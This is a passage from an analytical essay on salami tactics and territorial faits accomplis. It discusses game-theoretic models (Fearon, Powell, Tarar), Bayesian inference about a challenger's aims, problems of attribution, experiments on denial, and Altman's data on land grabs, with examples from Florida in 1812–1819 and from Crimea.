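The formula comes from comparing a war now with a war one period later. By accepting a slice, the defender delays the cost of war, which is worth c₂(1 − δ) to it. But it permanently loses the slice and the better odds the slice would have given it, a total loss of the slice's size divided by 1 − δ. The challenger picks the slice that makes this loss equal to the gain from delay. Next period the defender faces the same comparison from a slightly weaker position, and again prefers to wait.

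Suppose a war would do the defender harm equal to what the whole territory yields in two periods (c₂ = 2), and let δ be 0.9. Each slice is then 2 per cent of the territory. If land had no effect on military power, the challenger could take 20 per cent immediately and would then have to stop. Fear of future weakness makes the defender more willing to fight, which reduces each slice to a tenth of that size, but the challenger can keep taking more. Fearon concludes that salami tactics generally work, because nobody will believe a threat of war over a thin enough slice.

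This result counts against the view that salami tactics depend on deception, because Fearon's defender knows where the series is heading and never makes a mistake. But the result depends partly on the choice Fearon gives the defender. Its only alternative to acceptance is a war to the finish, which is a disproportionate response to losing 2 per cent of anything. In Schelling's terms, the defender cannot divide its threat to match the small steps into which the challenger divides its act.

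The concessions also don't always continue until one side has nothing left. The outcome depends largely on how much a little extra land improves the odds of winning. When the effect is large, a condition Fearon calls offense dominance, the side that starts out weaker shrinks to nothing or nearly nothing. When the effect is small, the concessions lead from almost any starting point to a rough balance and stop there. A defender with good defensive ground can therefore let some early steps pass, because each one only slightly reduces its ability to resist the next, but a defender on an open plain would be unwise to rely on this.

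War breaks out in the model when the challenger cannot make a small enough advance. A river or a mountain range can make one small advance bring a sudden jump in military advantage, and Fearon mentions the Golan Heights as an example. The challenger would like to promise not to exploit the jump, but once across it would have every reason to break that promise. If one side is already unhappy enough with the existing division to prefer war, a patient defender will fight rather than yield the crossing. The same can happen when territory cannot be divided. Schelling thought that troops could hold at a river because both armies expected them to. Fearon adds a material reason, which applies even if nobody has ever thought of the river as a line.

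### Doubt about the challenger's aims

Fearon's defender gives way even though it knows that the challenger will keep going, whereas the defender in Powell (1996), *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, gives way because it is unsure what the challenger wants. Robert Powell had Britain in the 1930s in mind, and his defender is losing power relative to a rising challenger. It would rather meet limited aims than go to war. If the aims are unlimited, it would rather fight, and fight early, because it is getting weaker.

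A defender that stands firm at the outset would fight from a stronger position, but it runs a higher risk of fighting a challenger who would soon have been satisfied. Powell finds that in equilibrium the defender generally makes a series of concessions. A sensible policy of appeasement can therefore still lead to a worse war than the one the defender avoided. The choice looks foolish afterwards mainly because everyone then knows which kind of challenger the defender was facing.

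Powell and Fearon disagree about whether learning the challenger's aims would change the defender's decision. Powell's defender would fight if it knew for certain that those aims were unlimited, so anything that exposed the plan would be valuable, whereas Fearon's defender would act the same either way. In the ten-step example, Powell's logic applies to the early steps, where the defender's best choice depends on q, and something closer to Fearon's applies to the last few, where it no longer does.

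### Why seize when one could ask?

That leaves the question of why a challenger would seize territory when it could demand it, which Ahmer Tarar took up in *A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* (2016). *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (Hastey 2020) describes his model as a dispute between two states over something divisible. The dissatisfied state can either open negotiations or seize a part, and the balance of power between the two stays fixed.

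A challenger may prefer seizing to negotiating partly because of what the defender might do during talks. Jackson, the former Pentagon strategist, summarises Tarar's argument as a commitment problem, meaning that one side cannot make a believable promise about its later conduct. The defender may promise to negotiate in good faith, but the challenger suspects that it will use the time to reinforce until a seizure becomes impossible or much harder, a risk the challenger can remove by acting first. Tarar also finds that uncertainty can lead to a seizure, as an alternative to war or to accepting an ultimatum. In some conditions, the seizure itself leads to war.

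Tarar's model explains a first step better than a series of them. Maass objects that it leaves out repeated seizures and any response to them short of war. Hastey objects that it holds the balance of power fixed, so he builds a game in which power shifts steadily towards the challenger. The challenger can seize territory as it rises, and the defender can attack before the shift has gone too far. He finds that the option of seizing territory makes a preventive war by the defender more likely than in earlier models, where the rising side could only accept offers or attack. A declining state that expects to lose territory this way has less to gain from continued bargaining, and so less reason to delay war.

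That helps balance Fearon's model, in which the challenger always knows exactly how much it can take. Real challengers have to guess. In *Causes of War*, a survey of the theory, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) point out that a state's best bargaining strategy may involve a calculated risk of war, for instance by creating a fait accompli. A challenger following such a strategy will occasionally take too much, and the war that follows need not mean that it calculated badly.

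### Nuclear threats and small steps

A defender whose only answer to a trespass is to threaten nuclear war faces the same enormous cost of retaliation, r, at every step, large or small. In the ten-step example, with r at 20, retaliation was worthwhile if more than 40 was at stake. With r at 45, more than 90 would have to be at stake, so the defender would resist only at the first step, and only if it were about 90 per cent sure that the challenger would go on to take the rest. With r above 50, it would let the whole prize go.

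The risk of nuclear war makes retaliation less attractive even if nobody is considering launching missiles over a hillside. If nuclear war would mean a loss of 10,000 on the same scale, a local clash with a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to it adds 10 to the expected loss from retaliating. In a 1986 episode of the British television comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*, the prime minister recognized that he would fight a nuclear war only to defend the country, but that fighting one would be suicide and so could hardly defend it.

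The threat also makes the challenger's punishment, u, enormous, but the challenger multiplies u by 1 − p, the probability that the defender retaliates. If retaliation would hurt the defender so much that the challenger is sure the defender will accept the step, that probability is zero and the punishment drops out of the calculation, whatever its size. Making the threat more destructive can therefore weaken it against small steps. Maass connects this with the stability-instability paradox, the idea that when all-out war becomes unthinkable, rivals feel freer to push at lower levels. He does not think salami tactics need nuclear weapons, and he cites Florida as proof.

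The argument is weaker if the challenger has even a little doubt. Maass's p is exactly 0 or 1, but a government can rarely be certain what another will do. With a punishment of 10,000, a 1 per cent chance of retaliation means an expected loss of 100, the value of the entire prize in the example. To justify a step worth 10 without counting later gains, the challenger would have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that the defender would let it pass.

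## Why do defenders misjudge or tolerate a series they dislike?

When General Jackson captured the Spanish forts in Florida in 1818, the Spanish negotiator, Luis de Onís, came to believe that Jackson had acted without orders. *Salami Tactics* recounts that Spain signed Florida away the following year, although by then its leaders recognized American conduct as "Machiavellian". Onís was mistaken, and better intelligence might have corrected him. Spain's leaders understood what the Americans were doing but gave way because they expected to lose more by fighting. Even if that decision was a mistake, more information about American intentions would not have changed it.

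### How much one step should change the defender's mind

In the ten-step example, the defender should resist the first step if it thinks the chance that the whole series is coming is greater than one in three. It cannot see the challenger's plan, so it has to infer one from the steps. It can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much each step should change its estimate of that chance.

Suppose a defender starts with a 15 per cent suspicion that a challenger plans to take the whole prize. Out of 100 challengers who look alike from outside, 15 would be planners and 85 would want something limited. If 80 per cent of the planners and 40 per cent of the others would take a particular step, then 12 planners and 34 others take it. A defender who sees the step is facing one of those 46 challengers, so the chance that it faces a planner is 12 in 46, or 26 per cent. A second step of the same kind raises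 that to 41 per cent.

The figures of 80 and 40 matter only through their ratio, and 10 and 5 would give the same answer. In terms of odds, the rule is

odds of a plan after the step = odds before × (chance of the step under a plan ÷ chance of the step under a limited aim)

Suppose a defender sees a 15 per cent chance that the challenger is following a plan, and each step is twice as likely if there is one. The odds of a plan rise from 15:85 to 30:85 after the first step and 60:85 after the second, which is a 41 per cent chance. Resistance at the second step is worthwhile above 38 per cent, so the defender should fight there. If each step is only 1.2 times as likely under a plan, the chance after two steps is about 20 per cent, which is too low to justify fighting at that point.

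| Step | Resistance pays above | Suspicion if each step is twice as likely under a plan | Suspicion if each step is 1.2 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 26% | 17% |
| 2 | 38% | 41% | 20% |
| 3 | 43% | 59% | 23% |
| 4 | 50% | 74% | 27% |
| 5 | 60% | 85% | 31% |
| 6 | 75% | 92% | 35% |

The defender in the last column notices every step, reasons correctly and grows more suspicious each time, but never has a good enough reason to fight. By the sixth step its suspicion has more than doubled, but the level of suspicion that would justify fighting has risen from 33 to 75 per cent. With these numbers, the same thing happens whenever the ratio is below about 1.53.

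A challenger can therefore act in full view if it chooses steps an innocent party might also take. It also does better to leave any revealing step until late. Suppose one step in the slow series is four times as likely if the challenger has a plan as if it has none. If that step comes fourth, the defender's suspicion jumps to 55 per cent, which is enough to justify fighting. If it comes sixth, suspicion reaches 64 per cent, but that is no longer enough.

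The calculation leaves out the option of fighting later, which would make the defender more patient at the early steps. It also favours the challenger by holding the ratio constant. A challenger with limited aims stops once it has what it wanted, so a series should become harder to explain innocently as it gets longer. If a government says it wants three hillsides, seizing a fourth shows that it wants more than it said. Fishing and self-defence remain plausible explanations for longer, because neither has a natural end.

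### Private citizens, legal claims and pledges

The American campaign in Florida shows several ways to take steps that reveal little. In March 1812 George Mathews, an agent of President Madison, gathered 70 Georgians and nine Floridians who called themselves "Patriots" and seized the border town of Fernandina and Amelia Island. When Britain protested, Madison disavowed Mathews, but he told the governor of Georgia not to force the Patriots to give the land back. He later added that if Spain refused them amnesty, that would be reason enough to delay its return.

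Fishing boats can also disguise a government's moves at sea, since fishermen work in disputed waters whether or not a government sends them. The disguise is imperfect, however. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) points out that China's maritime militia uses purpose-built boats. A private fisherman would have little reason to buy one. A research platform at a disputed reef such as Scarborough Shoal is also hard to interpret, because governments with innocent aims carry out scientific work too.

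Legal claims help an expansionist state hide its aims because states with modest aims make them too. Madison justified annexing Baton Rouge by citing a crisis of Spanish authority that his own agent had been sent to encourage. Jackson appealed to self-defence, and President Monroe argued that a country unable to control a territory loses jurisdiction over it. Some governments prepare such arguments systematically. *Deterring Gray-Zone Warfare* (Mullins, 2026) describes Chinese thinking about "three warfares": legal warfare, the shaping of public opinion and psychological pressure.

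A challenger can also promise to stop. In 1816 Madison offered to give up American claims west of the Sabine River, on the edge of Texas, in return for East Florida, and the treaty of 1819 fixed a boundary there. Six years later John Quincy Adams, by then president, told his minister in Mexico to suggest moving the border further west. A government's promise to stop is weak evidence of its intentions, because a government planning to break the promise would say the same thing. Breaking it is strong evidence, but by then Spain had lost Florida and Mexico was the neighbour with reason to worry.

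### Doubt about who acted

Sometimes the defender cannot tell who attacked it. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender that faces several possible attackers and, because its evidence is imperfect, may miss an attack, perceive one that never happened, or blame the wrong party. If retaliating gives the defender a benefit of y, and hitting an innocent party subtracts 1 from that benefit, it should retaliate only when it thinks the probability that the suspect is guilty is above 1 − y. If y is 0.3, for example, it must be more than 70 per cent sure.

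Suppose two suspects, A and B, attack equally often, and the evidence after an attack is three times as likely if B did it. The defender is 75 per cent sure of B and retaliates. If A becomes three times as active as B, the same evidence leaves the defender only 50 per cent sure of B, so B escapes retaliation without having hidden anything. B then has reason to attack more often, which makes A less suspect.

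Some attackers deliberately exploit defenders' tendency to suspect states known for hacking. North Korea already had that reputation when, according to American officials, Russian military intelligence routed its cyber attack on the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean addresses. Alexander Wolitzky told MIT News that a habit of blaming Russia and China first would let North Korea and Iran act with impunity.

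In this model, better detection can weaken deterrence if the attackers behind the additional attacks it reveals are hard to identify. Seeking too much certainty can also weaken deterrence, because a defender who sometimes gets conclusive proof may stop acting on evidence that is merely strong.

The model fits cyber attacks better than seizures of land, which usually have an obvious beneficiary. Doubts about a land seizure tend to be about who ordered it, as with the unmarked soldiers in Crimea. But a defender can treat a government and the local freebooters as two separate suspects. In 1817 the Scottish adventurer Gregor MacGregor seized Amelia Island and declared a "Republic of the Floridas". American leaders privately welcomed such men, whose activity made it more believable that any given raid was private.

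### Seeing a plan where there is none

Maass argues that leaders in a rivalry are also inclined to overestimate the other side's ambitions, partly because people tend to attribute an adversary's unwelcome actions to hostile intent and overlook the adversary's circumstances. The strain of a crisis and the memory of earlier conflicts strengthen this tendency.

In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, intruders broke into American military computer networks. The attacks appeared to come from Abu Dhabi, and investigators initially blamed Iraq. The United States even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. Baliga and colleagues report that the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

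When Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956, the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, was reminded of the 1930s and thought that the seizure would lead to others if nobody responded. Britain and France joined Israel in attacking Egypt, but American pressure soon forced them to stop.

Even a defender who judges the odds correctly will fight some unnecessary fights. In the example, it should resist at the second step, when it sees a 41 per cent chance that the challenger won't stop. In the other 59 cases out of 100, it fights a challenger who would have stopped, losing 20 to save an average of 5. These fights will look like paranoia afterwards, though the policy was right given what the defender knew.

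The same uninformative steps can lead to either error, depending on the defender's initial belief. A defender that starts with a suspicion of 40 per cent is already above the 33 per cent threshold for fighting, so it would fight over the first step even if it learned nothing from it. A defender that starts at 15 per cent may let the entire slow series pass.

### Denials that few people should believe

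A government's reason for denying something is less obvious when the evidence against it is public. *Denying the Obvious* (Bloch and McManus, 2024) used three survey experiments with Americans to test whether such denials help. Respondents read a fictional news report in which warships attacked American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sank two. Everyone read evidence of who was responsible. Some then read that the accused country had claimed the attack, and others that it had denied it. The researchers combined support for condemnation, sanctions, airstrikes and invasion into a scale from 0 to 100.

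| Accused country | Evidence | Respondents | Change in support for escalation after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Independent observers | 954 | −14 |
| Qatar | Independent observers | 477 | −20 |
| Iran | Eyewitnesses, satellite images, intelligence and press investigations | 492 | about −3 |

In the first experiment, average support for an airstrike fell by 22 per cent and for war by 19 per cent. The result in the third experiment was too small to be significant by the usual standard, but Iran's denial still made respondents less certain of its guilt, despite the evidence they had just read.

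Bloch and McManus estimate that doubt about responsibility accounted for 32 per cent of the effect of a denial in the first experiment and 60 per cent in the second. Less worry about the country's reputation accounted for a little over a fifth in each, and feeling less insulted for about a tenth. These shares are rougher than the overall effects, because the researchers could assign denials at random but could only measure what respondents felt. They illustrate the role of reputation with a professor who forbids outside reading in class. She can ignore a student looking at a phone without losing much authority, because she could plausibly have missed it. She would lose more by ignoring a student who holds up a newspaper.

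An earlier experiment by Pischedda and Cheon found no such effect. Whether Russia claimed or denied responsibility for an explosion at a NATO base made no significant difference to American support for an airstrike or a war. This may be because of Russia's military strength. If most people already think that fighting a country is too dangerous, a denial can't reduce support much further.

Sukin and Hedgecock asked 735 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, a related question. Each cadet read about an attack in Somalia that caused casualties among American soldiers and Somali civilians. The attack was either armed or cyber, and the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor. The researchers assumed that cyber attacks and attacks by insurgents are easier to deny, but none of the scenarios included an actual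 denial.

Sukin and Hedgecock conclude that deniability makes escalation more likely but milder. About 41 per cent of cadets chose to escalate after a cyber attack, against 5 per cent after an armed one. Much of that gap comes from their definition of escalation, which included answering a cyber attack with armed force, or answering a proxy's attack by hitting its sponsor. A cadet who read about an armed attack by the Iranian army could not escalate in this sense. To account for this, they compare the answers with random choice. After a cyber attack by the sponsored group, 54 per cent of cadets escalated, against the 43 per cent expected from random choice. The effect seems real, but smaller than the gap between 41 and 5 per cent.

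The cadets were much less willing to attack Iran when it acted through a proxy, which is the more useful result for a government thinking of using one. When the Iranian army carried out the attack, 27 per cent of the cadets wanted an armed attack on Iran. When the sponsored insurgents did, only 7 per cent wanted one, although 71 per cent of the cadets in that group thought the insurgents' ties to Iran were strong.

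Experiments disagree about whether the public tolerates small harms more readily than large ones. In a study of cyber attacks reported in The World's *Ladder Theory Part II* (2022), Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave found that Americans chose harsher retaliation as the harm grew, though not linearly. Billions of dollars of damage drew about the same response as several deaths. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2021), Shandler, Gross and colleagues showed news reports of attacks to 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel, and found that only lethal cyber attacks led to strong calls for military strikes. In *Responding to uncertainty* (2023), however, Hedgecock and Sukin found high support for retaliation whatever the scale of the attack. Support depended most on how certain the government was of the attacker's identity and how soon it knew.

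If the first two studies are right, a challenger should above all avoid killing anyone. Sinking two tankers is a much larger provocation than most steps in a series, so the experiments on denial provide only limited evidence about small encroachments.

### Having to move first

Even a defender who correctly understands a step has to start the fight to resist it, a reversal of roles that Snyder and Diesing described in 1977. Moving first increases the defender's loss from retaliation, because the defender may be blamed for the war. The law contributes to this because states may use force only in self-defence or with the authorization of the United Nations Security Council, and many limited steps are not clearly armed attacks. Maass argues in *Legal Deterrence by Denial* (2025) that international law has in this way indirectly helped to create the gray zone. In the ten-step example, if blame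 raised the defender's loss from 20 to 25, the defender would need to be 44 per cent sure that there was a plan before resisting the first step, up from 33 per cent.

Governments may also have no office responsible for responding. Jackson observes that American policymakers mostly deal with competition by managing crises, planning future forces and writing strategy documents. A step too small to cause a crisis doesn't prompt crisis management, and force planning and strategy writing are too slow to stop it.

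### Leaders who put off the cost

A defender that resists must give something up now, mostly to prevent future losses. In *Over the Horizon* (2017), the political scientist David Edelstein argues that leaders tend to put off dealing with long-term threats and hope to benefit from cooperation in the meantime. He calls the choice of when to act a "now-or-later" dilemma. He writes in The Page 99 Test (2017) that Britain faced this dilemma over Germany in the 1920s and was too absorbed in its immediate economic troubles to deal with a possible later threat.

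Impatience makes a leader much less willing to resist in the ten-step example. If the leader gives each later loss a fifth less weight than the one before it, the suspicion needed to justify resisting the first step rises from 33 to 87 per cent, and from the fourth step onwards even certainty is not enough. This leader would let the whole series pass, even in the more revealing version, where suspicion reaches 41 per cent at the second step and 59 per cent at the third.

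A president would reason in exactly this way if he cared only about losses during his own term and had a one-in-five chance of leaving office before each new step. The choice is rational for him but bad for the country. This reasoning also gives the challenger a reason to space its steps widely. In Fearon's game, where both sides are equally patient, lowering the weight on the next period from 0.9 to 0.8 increases each slice from 2 to 8 per cent of the territory.

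But a defender's time horizon can lengthen. In *The Persistence of Great Power Politics*, Edelstein argues that the United States and China cooperated for decades because Washington focused on nearer threats while Beijing waited. When China became more assertive in the South China Sea, Americans began to worry about its long-term intentions. *Why Great Powers Procrastinate*, the Takshashila Institution's review of Edelstein's book, notes that a patient challenger does better to keep such intentions uncertain. The existing power can then tell itself that the threat may never arrive.

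### Allies and agencies that disagree

If a defender needs an ally's help, the more reluctant of the two decides whether they fight. They can disagree about whether to stop the challenger even if they agree about what it is doing. Suppose that in the ten-step example an ally would lose as much as the defender by fighting, but cares half as much about the territory. To resist the first step, it would have to be 78 per cent sure that the challenger had a plan, and at the second, 88 per cent sure. After the third, it would not fight even if it were certain.

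Spain looked for help over Florida, but after the Napoleonic Wars the other European powers cared more about stability on the continent, and Britain preferred to press Spain for trade concessions. The powers did not invite the Spanish king to their conference at Aix-la-Chapelle in October 1818, where the British foreign secretary secured an agreement to refuse Spain military aid whatever terms it offered.

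Distant allies also have a motive to doubt the evidence. Bloch and McManus expect governments outside a dispute to use a denial as an excuse to stay out, though their experiments did not test this. A guarantor can also have some legitimate reason to question its ally's account of who started an incident. Edelstein warns that a smaller state might provoke China in order to draw the United States in.

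Disagreement inside a government can also delay its response. Maass notes that when the intruders are fishermen or unidentified hackers, ministries may argue over which of them is responsible. The delay gives the challenger time to strengthen its position and gives opponents of escalation time to use the challenger's pretext in the domestic debate, even if few people believe it.

### Habit and the memory of what was lost

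None of the explanations so far requires a defender to be irrational, except perhaps the tendency to see hostile intent everywhere, and that tendency would make defenders less likely to tolerate a series. Tolerance alone therefore does not show that defenders have become used to a series, so psychological explanations need separate evidence.

One such explanation is that defenders get used to what they have lost. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses weigh more heavily than equal gains. A state that has just lost a hillside still thinks of it as its own. Over time, it may come to see the new border as normal, and then taking the hillside back feels like a gamble for a gain rather than a way to undo a loss.

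In the earlier hillside example, this could decide whether the defender fights. The hillside was worth 10, the defender expected to lose another 10 later, and fighting meant losing 8 for an even chance of saving both. Suppose losses count double. While the defender still sees the hillside as its own, fighting saves an expected 20 against a loss of 16, so it fights. Once it has accepted the loss, regaining the hillside counts as a gain and is not doubled. Fighting is then worth an expected 15 against the same loss of 16, so the defender gives up, although nothing on the ground has changed. Maass concludes that a challenger has reason to make its gain look permanent quickly, because leaders are slow to adjust their reference points and may want to fight in the meantime.

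Habituation means that repeated exposure makes each new incident less alarming. It predicts that officials will worry less as a series goes on, whereas the Bayesian account predicts that they will worry more but still not act, because the threshold for acting rises faster than their suspicion. Edelstein describes American officials growing more nervous about China while its expansion in Asia met little resistance, which fits the Bayesian account better. But this is a broad impression of one case, and officials might have become used to individual incidents even as their general concern grew.

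The experiments by Bloch and McManus and by Sukin and Hedgecock cannot settle the question, since each respondent read about only one attack. One of the West Point cadets raised the possibility of a series unprompted. The cadet opposed holding Iran to account "just yet" but thought stronger action would be right if the attacks continued.

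## How often do states take territory this way, and with what result?

*Taking Territory*, a book by the political scientist Dan Altman, draws on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). Before 1945, states often attempted conquest by starting a war and then trying to occupy a large territory. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war over it. Altman finds that this method, the fait accompli, is now the main form of conquest.

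The 175 attempts include conquests of both kinds. In 2017, Altman published separate figures for faits accomplis from 1918 to 2016. The two totals count different things, so the difference between them is not the number of seizures since 2016.

### What counts as a land grab

*Wanna Conquer Some Territory?*, in The National Interest, reports that Altman divides conquest into brute force, coercion and the fait accompli, and illustrates them with an armed robber. The robber can kill the victim and take the wallet, threaten to shoot unless the victim hands it over, or grab it and expect the victim not to press the matter. Altman calls a fait accompli that takes territory a "land grab".

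Brute force and a land grab can look alike, since both may begin with troops crossing a border. Altman separates them by scale and purpose. A challenger who makes a land grab "aims to escape escalation rather than prevail after it", and does not try to destroy or disarm the defender. He therefore does not count Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait as a land grab. He does count Argentina's 1982 seizure of the Falklands, as a fait accompli that went wrong, because Argentina thought Britain would accept it. Judging a government's purpose takes some guesswork, and knowing how the case ended probably influences the judgment. A seizure that led to a long war will tend to look as if it had been meant as a conquest.

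The Falklands case also shows that a land grab need not be a step in salami tactics. Maass's definition of salami tactics requires the prospect of further gains, which Argentina probably did not have in mind. Altman's definition of a land grab has no such requirement.

Altman compares land grabs with coercion by counting the times a publicly declared threat led a state to give up territory. This leaves out private threats. John Quincy Adams's warning to Onís that Spain might soon have no Florida left to give would not count, even if the data went back to 1819. Some transfers that look like ordinary diplomacy probably had a private threat behind them, so the count of coerced cessions is more likely to be too low than too high. The count also leaves out threats that failed, so the comparison shows how land changed hands, but not whether threats were more or less likely to work than seizures.

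### From threats to seizures

Altman found 112 land grabs and 13 cessions won by public threat between 1918 and 2016. Maass presumably used these two numbers to conclude that faits accomplis have been about nine times as likely to gain territory. Altman also gives totals for 1945 onward, so readers can work out the earlier figures by subtraction.

| Period | Land grabs | Cessions won by public threat | Land grabs per cession |
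|---|---|---|---|
| 1918–1944 | 30 | 11 | 2.7 |
| 1945–2016 | 82 | 2 | 41 |
| Whole period | 112 | 13 | 8.6 |

States made about 1.1 land grabs a year both before and after 1945, though The National Interest describes faits accomplis as "on the rise". The number of states roughly tripled over the same decades, so the rate per state fell, but many of the new states also inherited badly marked borders. Public threats won territory far less often after 1945, about once every 36 years compared with once every two and a half years before.

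Altman's total of 112 land grabs includes 28 immediate attempts by defenders to retake the land they had lost. Without these, there are 84 original seizures, or 6.5 for each coerced cession.

The adjustment also gives a rough idea of how defenders respond. In a third of the original seizures, they tried to retake the land at once. In the rest, they may still have imposed sanctions, retaliated elsewhere or fought later. The true share that fought back at once could be higher, because Altman describes the 112 cases as land grabs that "seized territory", which might exclude counterattacks that took nothing.

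Altman writes that most land grabs do not start wars and that long wars of attrition are rarer still. Yet he argues in *Taking Territory* that miscalculated faits accomplis have set off many of the wars since 1945. These findings are compatible because a small share of many seizures can still amount to many wars. If one in eight of the 82 land grabs since 1945 had led to war, for example, there would have been about ten wars. A challenger might find these odds attractive, and a government worried about where the next war will start has good reason to watch small seizures.

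Altman calls the fait accompli a calculated risk because the result depends on whether the challenger has correctly judged how much the defender will tolerate. The measured success rate also depends on how long the challenger must keep the land to count as successful. After one month, Argentina's seizure of the Falklands and Russia's seizure of Crimea would both have counted as successes. Argentina held the Falklands for only about ten weeks. Russia has held Crimea since 2014, but since 2022 it has been fighting a much larger war in which Crimea is also at stake.

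### Empty land and unclear borders

*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) found that challengers increasingly chose to seize places where this was less likely to lead to war, such as those with few inhabitants and no garrison.

A garrison matters partly because it changes who has to start the fighting. If there are troops on an island, the challenger usually has to attack them or force them out. Without them, it can land unopposed, and the defender then has to attack. A small population also makes seizure easier, because fewer people can resist and the defender's public is less likely to demand a rescue. In Maass's framework, the challenger loses less by taking the step, and the defender has less to win by fighting.

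Challengers also often choose places where ownership is unclear. In his MIT doctoral dissertation, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) found that two thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a "geographical gray area", meaning either an island lying awkwardly between two countries' main territories or a stretch of border whose position is ambiguous. (The term has little to do with the "gray zone".) Altman concludes that land in such places is easier to take without provoking a war, which makes attempts more likely.

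This fits Schelling's argument that an intruder benefits from vagueness in a commitment. But the figure of two thirds is hard to interpret without knowing how common such places are among all disputed places. If two thirds of disputed places were islands or ambiguous borders, challengers choosing at random would produce the same figure. If only a quarter were, challengers would be seizing them at about six times the rate of other disputed places. The share may well be high, since states rarely dispute land whose ownership is perfectly clear.

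It is also hard to learn from past seizures how much a garrison helps, because the data leave out any attempts that garrisons prevented. Suppose 200 disputed places are alike except that half have garrisons, and that over some decades they have the following history.

| | 100 places with a garrison | 100 places without |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted seizures | 2 | 20 |
| Wars that follow | 1 | 2 |
| Wars per attempt | 50% | 10% |
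| Wars per place | 1% | 2% |

In this example, garrisons prevented nine tenths of the seizures and half of the wars. Someone who studied only the 22 attempts would miss this, and might conclude that garrisons are dangerous because attacks on garrisoned places were five times as likely to lead to war. The few challengers who attack a garrison anyway are also likely to be unusually determined, which further raises the war rate for these attacks.

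Places with garrisons also differ from places without them in other ways, because governments tend to station troops where they care most about the land or most expect an attack. Altman's finding that challengers avoid garrisons is therefore more useful to a defender than a comparison of how challengers' attempts turned out, but it doesn't prove that adding a garrison to an empty island would protect it.

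### A rule against conquest or a fear of war?

Many scholars have attributed the decline of conquest to the territorial integrity norm, the shared rule that states should not use force to change borders. Mark Zacher made an influential case for this explanation in 2001. On this view, conquest fell sharply after 1945 and had almost ended by the mid-1970s because governments had come to regard it as illegitimate.

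Altman accepts that attempts to conquer whole states declined, but argues that earlier researchers missed many attempts to take parts of states, which remained far more common than they thought. If governments had come to reject changing borders by force, these small seizures should have become rarer too. He found no such decline where the places seized were small and had features that make war less likely. He concludes that states are restrained mainly from aggression that risks war, and that the decline of war changed conquest, the reverse of the usual explanation.

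The argument depends on what one thinks the norm forbids in practice. Governments may sincerely reject conquest and still not think one uninhabited island is worth a crisis. The norm would then have a threshold, as a treaty commitment does, and challengers would keep their attempts below it. Large conquests would disappear and small ones would continue, which is the pattern Altman found. One could distinguish the two explanations by comparing large seizures that are unlikely to lead to war, such as a big stretch of empty desert, with small ones that are likely to, such as a garrisoned border town. States should be readier to take the desert if fear of war restrains them, and readier to take the town if the flagrancy of the violation matters instead. There may be few cases to compare, because large territories usually have people and troops in them.

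The collapse of coercion also offers some support for the view that the norm matters. A state that wins land by threat normally wants a treaty to confirm it, and under the Vienna Convention of 1969 a treaty obtained by the threat of force is void. A coerced treaty is therefore worth less than it was in 1938. But the trend also fits Altman's explanation, because threats would stop working if nobody believed that the challenger would go to war.

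The year 1945 may be less of a turning point than either side assumes. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, looks for territorial integrity among the empires of the nineteenth century, which were themselves taking land. If the idea already played a role then, its existence after 1945 cannot by itself explain why conquest changed.

The disagreement matters to small states because, if other governments object mainly to war, they may put pressure on whichever side seems about to start one. After a fait accompli, that is often the defender.

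### Officers who want to be seen

The term "salami tactics" implies a government that wants the land or what the land will lead to. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, doubt that this describes most seizures since 1945. They find that the territory's material value and its residents' ethnic ties mostly do not explain why disputes escalate. More often, they argue, people seize territory "to be seen seizing it". Military officers in particular may take small pieces of disputed land to win promotion or political office, especially in countries where the military has a lot of political power.

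There is some independent evidence that military power inside a state matters. Sechser (2004), in *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?*, tested the common belief that officers are more cautious than civilians about using force, and found that states under military government were significantly more likely to start militarized conflicts. This doesn't show that officers wanted promotions, and the causation may partly run the other way, since soldiers are also likely to take power in a country whose borders are under threat.

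Local agents also expanded states' territory in earlier periods. *Inadvertent Expansion*, by the political scientist Nicholas Anderson, examines cases in which people at the edges of a state or empire acquired territory that its leaders had not planned to take. The leaders were more likely to accept the territory when they thought keeping it carried little geopolitical risk. Andrew Jackson's campaign in Florida partly fits this pattern. He went further than President Monroe was willing to defend in public, but Monroe's government made use of what he had done. Jackson later became governor of Florida and then president.

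This makes it hard to infer a strategy from the historical record. Suppose officers seize land more or less at random, and their governments then keep the gains that seem safe and return the rest. Nearly all the lasting gains will have come from weak or distracted defenders. A historian could easily conclude that the governments had chosen their targets carefully, when they had only chosen which gains to keep.

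If Altman and Lee are right, many seizures were not salami tactics in Maass's sense, because no leader had a policy of making further gains. A defender should also learn less from each seizure about whether the challenger has a plan. In the Bayesian example, the defender's suspicion depended on how much more likely a step was with a plan than without one. Ambitious officers would take steps either way, which brings the ratio of the two probabilities closer to one.

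The defender may still have reason to resist. In the ten-step example, its decision depends on how likely the remaining steps are to follow, whoever takes them and why. An officer who wins promotion by taking a hillside gives the next officer a reason to take another. The defender can then lose as much land to a series of seizures that nobody planned as to a planned one. Threatening the challenger's government may be less effective against an unplanned series, however, because the officer gets the promotion while the country suffers any punishment. The defender might do better to make the next attempt likely to fail, which would embarrass the officer who tries it.

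### Steps that leave no trace in the data

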